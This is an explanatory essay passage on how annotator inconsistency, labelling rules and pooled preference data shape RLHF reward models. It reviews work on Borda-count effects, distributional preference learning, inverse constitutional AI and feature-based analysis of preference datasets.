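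Ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of the HH-RLHF figure. Anthropic's workers and its researchers agreed 63% of the time. If everyone had the same chance of choosing the better answer on every pair, that chance would have to be about 0.75 to produce this level of agreement, so about a quarter of labels would favor the worse answer even if no one rejected a principle.

Buyl and colleagues' own results support this explanation. The two reward models they trained on the HH-RLHF labels went against the consensus in about 22% of cases, compared with 28.9% for people. Training tends to average out random choices, so some of people's disagreement with the consensus was probably noise.

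GPT-4o's mistakes would raise the measured rates further. If it picked the wrong side of a consensus 10% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to the annotators' choices, the true rates would be about 24% for HH-RLHF and 5.5% for PKU-SafeRLHF. With a 14% error rate, they would be about 21% for HH-RLHF and almost zero for PKU-SafeRLHF. These error rates are hypothetical but plausible, given how often GPT-4o disagreed with hand labels in Zhang and colleagues' study.

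Other language models disagreed with GPT-4o's consensus too. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose against it in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%. GPT-4o did so in only 0.65%, which Buyl and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o agreeing with itself. The models had the option of choosing neither answer, and the measure leaves those pairs out. Most human annotators had to pick one, so their figures include more pairs on which they had hardly any preference.

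The measure is more informative when it compares labels from the same project. PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for which answer people preferred overall, which was more helpful and which was safer:

| Question | Chose against a consensus | Pairs of principles ranked in a different order from the overall labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 14.4% | – |
| Which is more helpful? | 20.0% | 25.6% |
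| Which is safer? | 14.0% | 32.1% |

Every row uses the same borrowed principles and the same judge, so any general bias in them should affect all three rows. Changing the question reverses the order of a quarter to a third of the pairs of principles. The last two percentages have standard errors of about 4 points, so they are too imprecise to show whether overall preferences are closer to helpfulness or to safety.

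Still, the data from Buyl and colleagues don't isolate the effect of a rule, because they don't include the same pairs labelled with and without one. Balagopalan and colleagues kept the items the same and varied the question, but didn't use pairs.

### Labels without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the assumption we have made so far, that annotators have values even if a rule hides them. They argue that developers should check whether labels express preferences at all before working out how to combine them. In surveys that the political scientist Philip Converse analysed in 1964, many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many probably had no opinion but answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

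Ghafouri and colleagues call such responses non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A developer can learn something about what a person cares about from a constructed preference, but the preference may change when the question does. Other labels are measurement artefacts, produced, for example, when an annotator doesn't read the answer. The rest express genuine preferences, although these can be unsettled too.

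To tell these apart, they suggest asking people for the same judgement more than once:

| Check | Procedure | What inconsistency suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Repeat an item in a later session | A non-attitude |
| Wording | Ask about an equivalent item in different words | A constructed preference |
| Order | Swap the positions of the two answers | Careless or hurried choosing |
| Related items | Ask about several items that involve one value | No coherent position on that value |

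None of these checks would detect that two annotators consistently mean different things by "helpful", for example if one means "informative" and the other means "comforting". To find this out, the organiser would have to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond to each item.

Ghafouri and colleagues ran such checks on two existing datasets of ratings on 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rated chatbots' answers, they found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These classifications depend heavily on the researchers' judgement of which subjects people could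 have preferences about. Because the researchers selected cases with inconsistent ratings, the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. In 71% of 281 observations, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17% they were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one person rated two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and 0.

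Their most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. If that is right, inconsistency makes the combined judgement more permissive as well as noisier.

### Does the inconsistency average out?

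The best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that reward models already allow for inconsistency, and even random labels do limited damage. Suppose the painkiller annotator has no rule but chooses at random 30% of the time. A then beats B 66% of the time instead of 73%, and beats C 77% of the time instead of 88%. The differences between the options' scores shrink, but their ranking stays the same.

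Some inconsistency would also disappear if annotators compared answers instead of rating them. An annotator who scores generously one day and harshly the next will rate the same answer very differently, but may prefer it to the same alternative on both days. Neither PRISM's scores nor PluriHarms's harm ratings show how often people would reverse a choice between two answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues respond that random noise can't explain why the inconsistent annotators were more permissive. But their filter compares how much a person's ratings vary within a subject, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, and ratings can vary within a subject without contradicting each other. Suppose one annotator rates a question about the normal dose of a painkiller at 5 and one about the fatal dose at 95, while another rates both at 90. If their other ratings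 vary by similar amounts, the first annotator will seem less consistent simply for noticing that the questions differ.

The filter may therefore favour people who apply a blanket rule to a subject over people who judge each case. That could also explain why the "consistent" half was stricter. In simulations with panels of five, drawing the panel from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, but drawing it from the less consistent half also changed the verdict on 11. Some prompts near the dividing line would change verdict with any change of panel, so a fairer test would compare the filter with randomly chosen halves. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

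Their evidence on wording is harder to dismiss. The two reactor requests received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, and the difference came from many annotators, not just the one who chose 100 and 0. If most people respond to wording the same way, collecting more labels won't remove the effect. It could also appear in comparisons if one of two equally risky answers uses more alarming words.

Rules complicate the consistency checks. An annotator with no opinion about the painkiller answers would value all three at 0. Following the house rule, they would take 3 off A and so choose B over A 95% of the time. If they saw the same pair twice, they would give the same label both times in 91% of cases. The original annotator, who values A more, chooses B 88% of the time under the rule and repeats the label in only 79% of cases. Someone with no values at stake can therefore look more reliable than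 someone whose values conflict with the rule, and a developer who filtered for consistency would be more likely to drop the second person.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking consistency by repeating only 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This should catch people whose ratings vary wildly, but it works poorly for pairwise comparisons. An annotator who chooses A over B 73% of the time will give matching labels on 61% of repeats, compared with 50% for someone choosing at random. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about 11 points, so the organiser can't reliably distinguish a mild preference from no preference.

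### Tired and distressed annotators

An annotator with settled values may still choose differently after eight hours of work or after reading distressing material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this could bias reward models. They focus on the annotator's state while labelling, including mood and attention, rather than lasting characteristics such as culture or political beliefs.

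In their model, each state has its own set of scores, and the dataset mixes choices made in all of them. Suppose the painkiller annotator, with no rule in force, chooses A over B 73% of the time when rested. After a shift spent labelling conversations about self-harm, they become wary of doses and lower A's score by 2, so A wins only 27% of the time. If half the labels come from each state, A and B win equally often and the reward model scores them the same. Collecting more labels in the same proportions won't change this.

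Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are more worried about conditions that push many annotators' choices the same way, such as a shared workload or the same stream of disturbing content, than about random effects of bad days, which would tend to cancel out. Comparing annotators with one another might not reveal the problem, because their choices would all have shifted together.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that distressed annotators might reward intense emotional validation, but they offer no data showing that this happens. Most public evidence of psychological strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers. Workers may move between these jobs, but preference datasets usually lack records of workloads, breaks or what someone read beforehand. The researchers propose checking released models for an intensely validating style.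 Even if that style were found, it could have many other causes, so it would be weak evidence about the annotators.

Testing the annotators themselves would be more direct. An organiser could randomly assign them to read distressing or neutral material, then have them all compare the same pairs. To study tiredness, the organiser could show them some of the same pairs at the start and end of a shift.

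When annotators are given a rule, it is hard to predict even the direction in which tiredness will shift their choices. Under the house rule, a rested annotator chooses A over B 12% of the time. If tiredness makes them overlook the dose in half of the comparisons, that rises to about 43%. If they instead stop weighing the answers' merits and just look for a dose to mark down, it falls to 5%. Labels from the end of a long shift could make the same person seem either much keener on doses or much more opposed to them.

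## What happens when labels made under different rules are pooled?

Suppose that halfway through a labelling project, the painkiller company introduces its rule against stating doses. Half the comparisons were made before the rule, but the dataset doesn't record which ones. A developer then fits one reward model to all the comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model as input. This includes the rule in force, who the annotator was and any momentary lapse of judgement. Their main real-world case is Anthropic's data, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harm. If these are merged without marking which is which, the question the annotators were answering becomes hidden context. Merging datasets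 from different companies can also create hidden context, for example if their annotators took different views of refusals.

### A ranking that neither group holds

The annotators' values are still 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the rule still takes 3 off A. Pooling averages the two sets of win rates:

| Pair | Before the rule | Under the rule | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
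| A against C | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| B against C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers in such data by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. A scores (0.43 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.50, B scores 0.65, and C scores 0.35.

The pooled ranking is therefore B, A, C. Annotators ranked the answers A, B, C without the rule and B, C, A under it, so the reward model has learned an order that annotators never used. Its fitted scores are about 0.43 for A, 0.85 for B and 0 for C. With the same starting model as before and β at 1, the chatbot would give answer A 31% of the time, compared with 67% if the developer had used only the earlier labels and 9% with only the later ones.

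*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring "breadth of acceptability rather than depth of support". B fits this description because it came first or second in both halves.

The result also depends on when the company introduced the rule. A ranks first if less than a third of the labels were made after the rule took effect, and last if more than two thirds were. If the company had waited until the project was three quarters finished, the same people with the same values would have produced a reward model that ranked A first.

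### Why training produces a Borda count

During training, wins push an answer's score up and losses push it down. The score settles when the model's predicted wins for the answer equal its wins in the data. In the pooled example, A's predicted chances of beating B and C must add up to 1.0, and B's predicted chances of beating A and C must add up to 1.3.

A higher score raises an answer's predicted chance against every opponent, so an answer with a larger total must have a higher score. B's total must be larger than A's to fit the data, so the model must score B higher. The same argument works for any two answers, so the scores must follow the order of the Borda counts.

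The proof assumes that the data contain every pair equally often and that the model can give each answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives a more general version, in which an answer's Borda score is its chance of being preferred to an answer drawn at random from those used for comparison. Whoever chooses the comparison answers therefore has some influence over the ranking.

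Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which one answer beats both of its rivals 60% of the time, while the second beats the third 90% of the time. The second answer gets the highest Borda score because it beats the third so often. If the developer removed the third answer, which few annotators rank first, the first would win. Xing traced almost the same pattern to uneven attention, but Siththaranjan's annotators are fully attentive and differ from one another.

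### Strong preferences count no more than weak ones

A comparison records which response someone preferred but not how strongly they preferred it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If developers train the chatbot on users' choices, it will mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

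Comparisons don't contain enough information to recover the average benefit across users, even with a better algorithm. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. If the second answer were instead worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1. Users would split evenly between the two answers in both cases, so no method that uses only their choices could tell which answer is better on average.

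Ordinary preference learning still ranks answers by their average value when hidden context adds the same sort of random noise to every answer. A prohibition doesn't meet this condition, because it affects only the answers it forbids.

The painkiller example shows that the strength of a rule can have little effect on pooled scores. Even if the rule is absolute and annotators never choose A once it is in force, the earlier labels mean that A still wins 37% of its pooled comparisons with B and 44% of those with C. Its Borda score falls only from 0.50 to 0.40, just below C's 0.41. The people who care most about a prohibition might find this limited effect alarming, but it also stops a small group with extreme views from controlling the outcome.

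### Why annotators might misreport

Voting theorists have long known that people can gain under Borda count by misstating their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can too. Suppose the two halves of the data come from two teams working at the same time, and only one team is bound by the rule. The unbound team wants A to rank first, but honest labels would rank B first.

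If the unbound team always chose A, instead of 73% or 88% of the time, A's Borda score would rise to 0.60 and B's would fall to 0.59. The team could make A's win safer by also choosing C over B every time, against its own values, which would lower B's score to 0.40. But if the team lied only about B and C and labelled A honestly, C, the answer it likes least, would come first with 0.53.

Annotators would need to know a lot about the other labels to do this well, and contractors paid by the hour may not care what the reward model learns. Members of the public who are asked to shape a chatbot's behaviour are more likely to have the incentive. None of this is evidence that annotators do it.

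*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a training method as strategyproof if no annotator can expect to get a model they truly prefer by labelling according to false preferences, whatever labels the others supply. The paper also defines a weaker standard that allows a small expected gain from doing so.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, 2025) aim instead to limit how much a group can gain. Under their standard, a group could guarantee its favourite answer only if it made up the whole population. RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model fails this test, because a slim majority can guarantee one answer.

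A simple way to pass would be to give each answer as often as people rank it first. But pairwise data don't determine those proportions, because different populations can produce identical win rates. If every pooled painkiller label came from someone with a fixed ranking, the share of people who put A first could be anywhere from 16% to 43%. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which proportions are possible and choose a policy that suits that range.

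### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL), in which the reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, it gives each answer a mean and a spread, and predicts choices with this formula:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(spread of A² + spread of B²))

Here Φ is the normal distribution's counterpart to the logistic function, as in Thurstone's model. In the other version, the model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide spread is meant to show that hidden context affects an answer, and the spread shouldn't disappear as the developer collects more labels.

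The researchers tested DPL on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They first trained reward models on the combined data as published, but the prompts showed which question the workers had answered, because attempts to provoke the chatbot look different from ordinary requests. So they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels matched the workers' 63% of the time when both used the same criterion.

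They then showed the reward models 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer. They also checked how often the models agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary request was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
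|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| DPL, mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, using low scores | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| DPL, ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, using low scores | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

"Using low scores" means ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, which penalises answers that do badly by either criterion. The improvement came from this ranking method, as DPL by itself made results slightly worse. The ordinary model ranked the harmful answer higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 25 for the best version. The other version did so in 38, an improvement too small to be sure of with this number of pairs.

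DPL also detected that the data were mixed. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between the answers' means, and attributed the rest to hidden context. For the version of DPL that uses a mean and spread, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together.

Relabelling made the test harder than it would have been with the original data. Pooling should likewise do less damage when the prompt reveals which rule applied. If the painkiller company had always banned doses for medical questions and never for gardening ones, a reward model could learn both policies. It can't learn both when the rule changed halfway through and the prompts stayed the same.

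Ranking answers by their lowest scores is a suitable precaution against jailbreaks, but it wouldn't recover the painkiller annotators' values. A would score 2 in one half of the data and −1 in the other, while B and C would stay at 1 and 0. The resulting ranking would be B, C, A, the same as the ranking under the rule. DPL can detect that people treated A in two different ways, but not which people were free to choose.

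### When the spread itself is arbitrary

Even the spread may tell us little about how much people disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that pairwise comparisons can't determine both the means and the spreads. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the predicted choices unchanged, as with ordinary rewards, and so does doubling all the means and spreads. Annotators compare only answers to the same prompt, so the scale could also vary from prompt to prompt. A spread of 2 for a painkiller answer and 1 for a tax answer therefore wouldn't show that people disagree more about painkillers.

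With only three answers, the ambiguity is worse. Both of these fits reproduce all three pooled win rates:

| | A: mean, spread | B: mean, spread | C: mean, spread | Ranking by low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 0.34, 1.48 | 0.62, almost 0 | 0, 1 | B, C, A |
| Second fit | 0.28, 1.48 | 0.62, 1 | 0, almost 0 | C, B, A |

Both correctly have A as the most disputed answer, but they differ on whether a cautious chatbot should give general information or refer the user to a doctor, and the comparisons can't show which is right. Adding a fourth answer would usually be enough to determine the relative spreads, if annotators compared it with the other three.

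Fang and colleagues add a dataset in which answers are judged individually. Each answer gets two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, which record whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, and A clears them 60% and 40% of the time, its mean must be 0.5 and its spread about 2. If B clears them 84% and 50% of the time, its mean and spread are both 1. The two percentages determine the two unknowns, and the bars supply the zero point and unit that comparisons lack.

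They tested the method on four datasets with several judgements per comparison, including MultiPref. These are some of the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, trained with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and tested on two sets of comparisons, RewardBench and PPE-P:

| Training data and test | Ordinary reward model | Mean and spread, no anchors | Mean and spread, with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
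| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |

Predicting a spread without anchors helped little. With anchors, accuracy rose by several points on RewardBench, but on PPE-P the gain was small for one dataset and absent for the other. Language models trained against the anchored rewards also did better, as judged by a separate reward model. Choosing answers by the lower end of the predicted range helped too, as it had in the jailbreak test.

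However, the anchors came from another reward model or from DeepSeek models acting as judges, and the comparison methods didn't have them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from copying a strong judge rather than from determining the spread. The bars were set from the distribution of the judge's scores, so an answer that cleared the lower bar wasn't necessarily one that people found acceptable. If annotators bound by the house rule supplied the anchors, the rule would affect those labels too.

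### Recording the rule and the annotator

It would be simpler for the company to note which rule was in force when each label was made, and who made it. The two records answer different questions:

| Recorded with each label | What the painkiller data can then show |
|---|---|
| Neither | One blended ranking: B, A, C |
| The annotator | Which people choose A and which avoid it, but not why |
| The rule | A ranking for each half, although different people may have labelled each |
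| Both, with some people working under both conditions | How far the rule changed each person's choices |

Knowing who gave each label is most useful if people label some pairs twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices can't show whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people, random inconsistency, or annotators who wanted to answer "neither". In the pooled data, up to 85% of the choices between A and B could be coin flips by people who would have preferred to abstain. An option to abstain would show how common this is, and repeated labels would reveal the lasting differences.

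Suppose separate teams worked before and after the rule. Two labels from randomly chosen annotators would disagree about A and B 49% of the time, but two labels from the same annotator would disagree only 30% of the time. For B and C, both figures would be 39%. The company could conclude that its annotators formed lasting groups with different labels over A, but not over B and C. It still couldn't tell whether one group disliked doses or was following the rule. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data that fit its assumptions.

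Recording the rule answers that question, provided that the rule varied independently of everything else. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) uses causal inference to explain the conditions. One problem arises when people label answers to prompts they wrote themselves. For example, medical experts ask more technical questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers, so a reward model may learn to favor technical answers for everyone who asks such a question. Recording expertise allows a developer to compare labels from people with similar expertise, but only if experts and other users each label both technical and plain answers.

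Likewise, if the company imposed its ban only on questions about overdoses, a perfect record of the ban wouldn't show what annotators would have chosen on those questions without the ban.

Developers who know which group each annotator belongs to can also decide how to combine the groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the best single policy for a mixed population maximises the average reward across types of user. Finding that policy requires some information about the annotators, and even a little helps. With labels from every type, a developer can learn the best policy, but not efficiently with methods like DPO that skip the reward model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes extensions of DPO for when nobody has recorded the types, some of which infer them from the labels while training a policy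 for each. This might separate the painkiller labels into two groups, but developers still wouldn't know which group was which.

Averaging labels across groups makes sense when the groups hold different values, but less so when one group is following a rule, because the average would then partly reflect the company's instructions.

### One label for each pair

Borda count can reject an answer that beats every other answer head to head. This would happen in the painkiller data if 35% of the labels dated from after the rule. A would beat B 52% of the time and C 67% of the time, but B's Borda score would be 0.61 and A's only 0.59. Voting theorists call an answer like A a Condorcet winner, and many think a good voting method should always choose it.

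Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well despite this flaw. They point out that developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. Each answer's win rate against each rival is then either 0% or 100%, so its Borda score depends only on how many rivals it beat. An answer that beat every rival must have the highest score, because every other answer lost at least once. If the labels form a complete ranking without cycles, the reward model recovers the whole ranking.

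This result requires exactly one person to have compared each possible pair of answers to the prompt. Different people may label different pairs, and their labels may form a cycle, although a cycle can leave no winner. OpenAI's practice of having one annotator rank four to nine answers meets this requirement, but a dataset with many answers per prompt and only some of the pairs labelled does not.

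When several people label each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote and training the reward model on the result as a single label. The model then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. This method, the Copeland rule, always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one. In the 35% example, it would restore A to first place. If half the labels were made under the rule, the ranking would still be B, A, C, because most of the pooled labels favour B over A.

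With one label per pair, the guarantee applies to the labels the developer happens to have. Suppose half the annotators are bound by the rule, and each painkiller pair gets one label from a randomly chosen annotator. B, the true majority winner, wins both its comparisons only 42% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons 24% of the time and C 11%, and in the remaining 22% the three labels form a cycle. The reward model will give the highest score to whichever option wins in the labels, even if a different draw of annotators would have produced another winner.

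## Can the principles behind a set of labels be read back in words?

Developers often use preference data without having the instructions that annotators followed. A reward model fitted to the labels will predict new labels, but nobody can look at its weights and tell what it rewards. A list of principles in plain words, such as "prefer answers that don't state a dose", would be easier to check. Buyl and colleagues had to borrow their list from another project, but other researchers try to infer the principles from the comparisons.

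### Proposing principles and testing them

In constitutional AI, a language model labels answers by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run this process backwards. They start with the labels and look for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them. Their procedure has five steps:

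1. A language model reads one comparison and its label and proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every comparison.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every comparison, marking which answer it favours or that it isn't relevant.
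5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons. It ranks the others by the number of labels they get right minus the number they get wrong, and the top few become the constitution.

To check the result, a language model labels new comparisons using the constitution, and the researchers count how often it matches the annotators.

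Findeis and colleagues tested whether a language model would follow a constitution that contradicted its default judgments. They took AlpacaEval, a public set of 648 comparisons, and reversed the labels. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels when asked only to pick the better answer. With a constitution derived from 65 comparisons, it matched 66% of the reversed labels on 65 others. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. On the original labels, a constitution made little difference because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. Measuring how well a constitution reproduces labels is therefore a weak test of any principle the language model already follows, which probably includes many companies' safety rules.

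The painkiller labels show how the procedure could go wrong when annotators are bound by a rule. In the labels made under the house rule, with equal numbers of each comparison, "Select the answer that doesn't state a dose" is relevant to two thirds of the comparisons and gets 81% of those right. "Select the more informative answer" is relevant to all of them but gets only 37% right, compared with 78% without the rule, because the rule reverses both comparisons that involve A. The program would keep the company's rule and discard the annotator's own value.

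"Select the answer that contains no numbers" and "select the answer that can't lead to an overdose" would also score 81% if they favoured the same answers. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that quite different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well. A principle that predicts the labels is therefore not necessarily one that annotators used.

### Combining the principles

A developer who has the right principles still needs to know how to combine them. In the painkiller case, the ban on doses conflicts with being informative whenever A is one of the two answers. Putting the ban first would reproduce 78% of the labels made under the rule, while putting informativeness first would reproduce 37%.

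Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a constitution should be evaluated together with whatever applies it. They found that a language model judging by a set of principles agreed with a majority vote among the same principles on only 73% of comparisons. Constitutions also differed between language models, with votes agreeing 73% of the time across models and 81% within a single model. A developer who predicts labels by reading a constitution may therefore expect labels quite different from the real ones.

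### Finding the differences before looking at the labels

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts with the answers and uses the labels only at the end. Its main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a list of features, using only a few at a time. This restriction makes each feature more likely to capture a single difference that recurs across many pairs.

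First, a text-embedding model converts each answer into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the program subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, about four of which are active for an average pair. A feature is positive if the first answer has more of it and negative if the second does.

The features don't come with names, so in the second step GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes how the answers differ. One description is "uses Markdown-style formatting: headings, lists, bold". A smaller model then marks 300 other pairs using only the feature's description. If its marks don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers drop the feature. On average, they kept about 20 of the 32 features.

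The third step estimates how each feature affects the log-odds of a choice, controlling for the difference in length. It uses the Bradley-Terry model again, but the score difference now comes from a named feature and the number of words. Movva and colleagues report the result as the change in win rate between pairs where the first answer has more of the feature and pairs where the second does.

They use "measurable preferences" for the features from the first two steps, on which the paired answers differ, and "expressed preferences" for those that also predict the labels. A company can list the measurable preferences before it pays for any labels. If doses were missing from the list, the company could check whether its filter had removed them.

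Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the two datasets had quite different measurable preferences. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and often differed in whether they engaged with a subject such as abortion at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote several answers meant to express diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or a tight budget.

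In the painkiller example, ignoring length and with no rule in place, an answer that states a dose wins 81% of its comparisons with answers that don't, a change in win rate of +61 points. Under the house rule, it wins 19%, a change of −61 points. The description of the feature would be the same in both cases.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. On five of them, they compared the features' predictions with those of a 3-billion-parameter reward model. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, which is a lot given that only about four features are active per pair. The share was 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset. The list of features therefore misses most of what a reward model can learn from Anthropic's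 labels. Some of what is missing may depend on how an answer fits its prompt, which isn't part of the autoencoder's input.

Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, which allowed another check. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair. It found at least one match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when it used four random inactive features. The autoencoder had never processed the explanations, so this is decent evidence that the features pick up things people notice. However, a match required only the same topic. If the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator wrote that they had enjoyed the discussion of AI, that counted as a match. Annotators can also be wrong about why they made their choices.

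The new method found more features that predicted the labels than Inverse Constitutional AI did, 43 out of 50 against 28, in a comparison of ten features per dataset. Its features were also more specific. Inverse Constitutional AI produced broad principles about answering clearly and missed Chatbot Arena users' tendency to prefer unsafe answers.

### Opposite preferences about refusals

The datasets differ most strikingly over requests that a cautious chatbot would refuse:

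| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate descriptions | −14 points |

As Movva and colleagues define the change, −31 points means that refusals on Chatbot Arena won roughly 35% of the time against answers of the same length that didn't refuse. In HH-RLHF, −14 points means that answers that engaged won about 43% of the time, so the preference against them was fairly weak.

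The obvious explanation is that the two groups have different values. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own requests and presumably wanted them fulfilled. Anthropic's paid crowdworkers may have cared more about harm, or about appearing to care about it.

The annotators' instructions could explain the difference just as well. Workers in Anthropic's red-teaming task had to pick the more harmful answer. According to Findeis and colleagues, the published data list the less harmful answer as chosen, whatever the workers thought of it. Chatbot Arena voters had no such instruction. Findeis and colleagues derived constitutions from 100 labels in each half of HH-RLHF. The harmlessness half produced principles against promoting illegal acts, while the helpfulness half produced principles about a helpful tone and engaging the user. Both halves came from the same project, so the task probably accounts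 for part of the difference between them, although the prompts differed too.

The requests also differ between the datasets. In HH-RLHF the feature concerns violence and crime, while the examples Movva and colleagues give from Chatbot Arena are mostly requests for sexual or crude fiction. Someone could accept such fiction and still object to advice on robbing a bank.

The answers also came from different sources, with Anthropic's written by its own early models and Chatbot Arena's by many companies' models. Voters may dislike the lecturing in some refusals more than they dislike caution. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the preference for sexual content remained after the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

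The annotators, instructions, requests and answers all differ between the two datasets, so no analysis of the existing labels can separate their effects. A rule could easily be enough on its own to explain the difference, since in the painkiller example it moves the figure by 122 points without any change in values. To find out, both groups would have to label the same pairs under both sets of instructions.

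### A rule, a correlate or a value

Some features predict labels only because they tend to occur with something else. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, probably because they wandered off the question. Someone who asked for outfit ideas for a formal event was told to rent or buy second-hand, and someone who wanted help building a website was told to choose a host that runs on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in general, including when a user asks about it.

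Values may be part of the explanation, though. The size of the effect varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, which would be surprising if only relevance mattered.

Length is a similar case. Findeis and colleagues tested the principle "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It was relevant to about 97% of comparisons in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and it matched the annotators' choice in about 57% of those. Longer answers often contain more of what people want, so the principle can predict choices even though hardly anyone wants an answer to be too long.

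An instruction can also be missing from the list of features. Anthropic's longer instructions called for humbler answers to important or sensitive questions, yet answers in HH-RLHF that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question had a win rate 14 points lower. Workers may have followed the instruction on the questions it covered, but it can't be inferred from the average across all questions.

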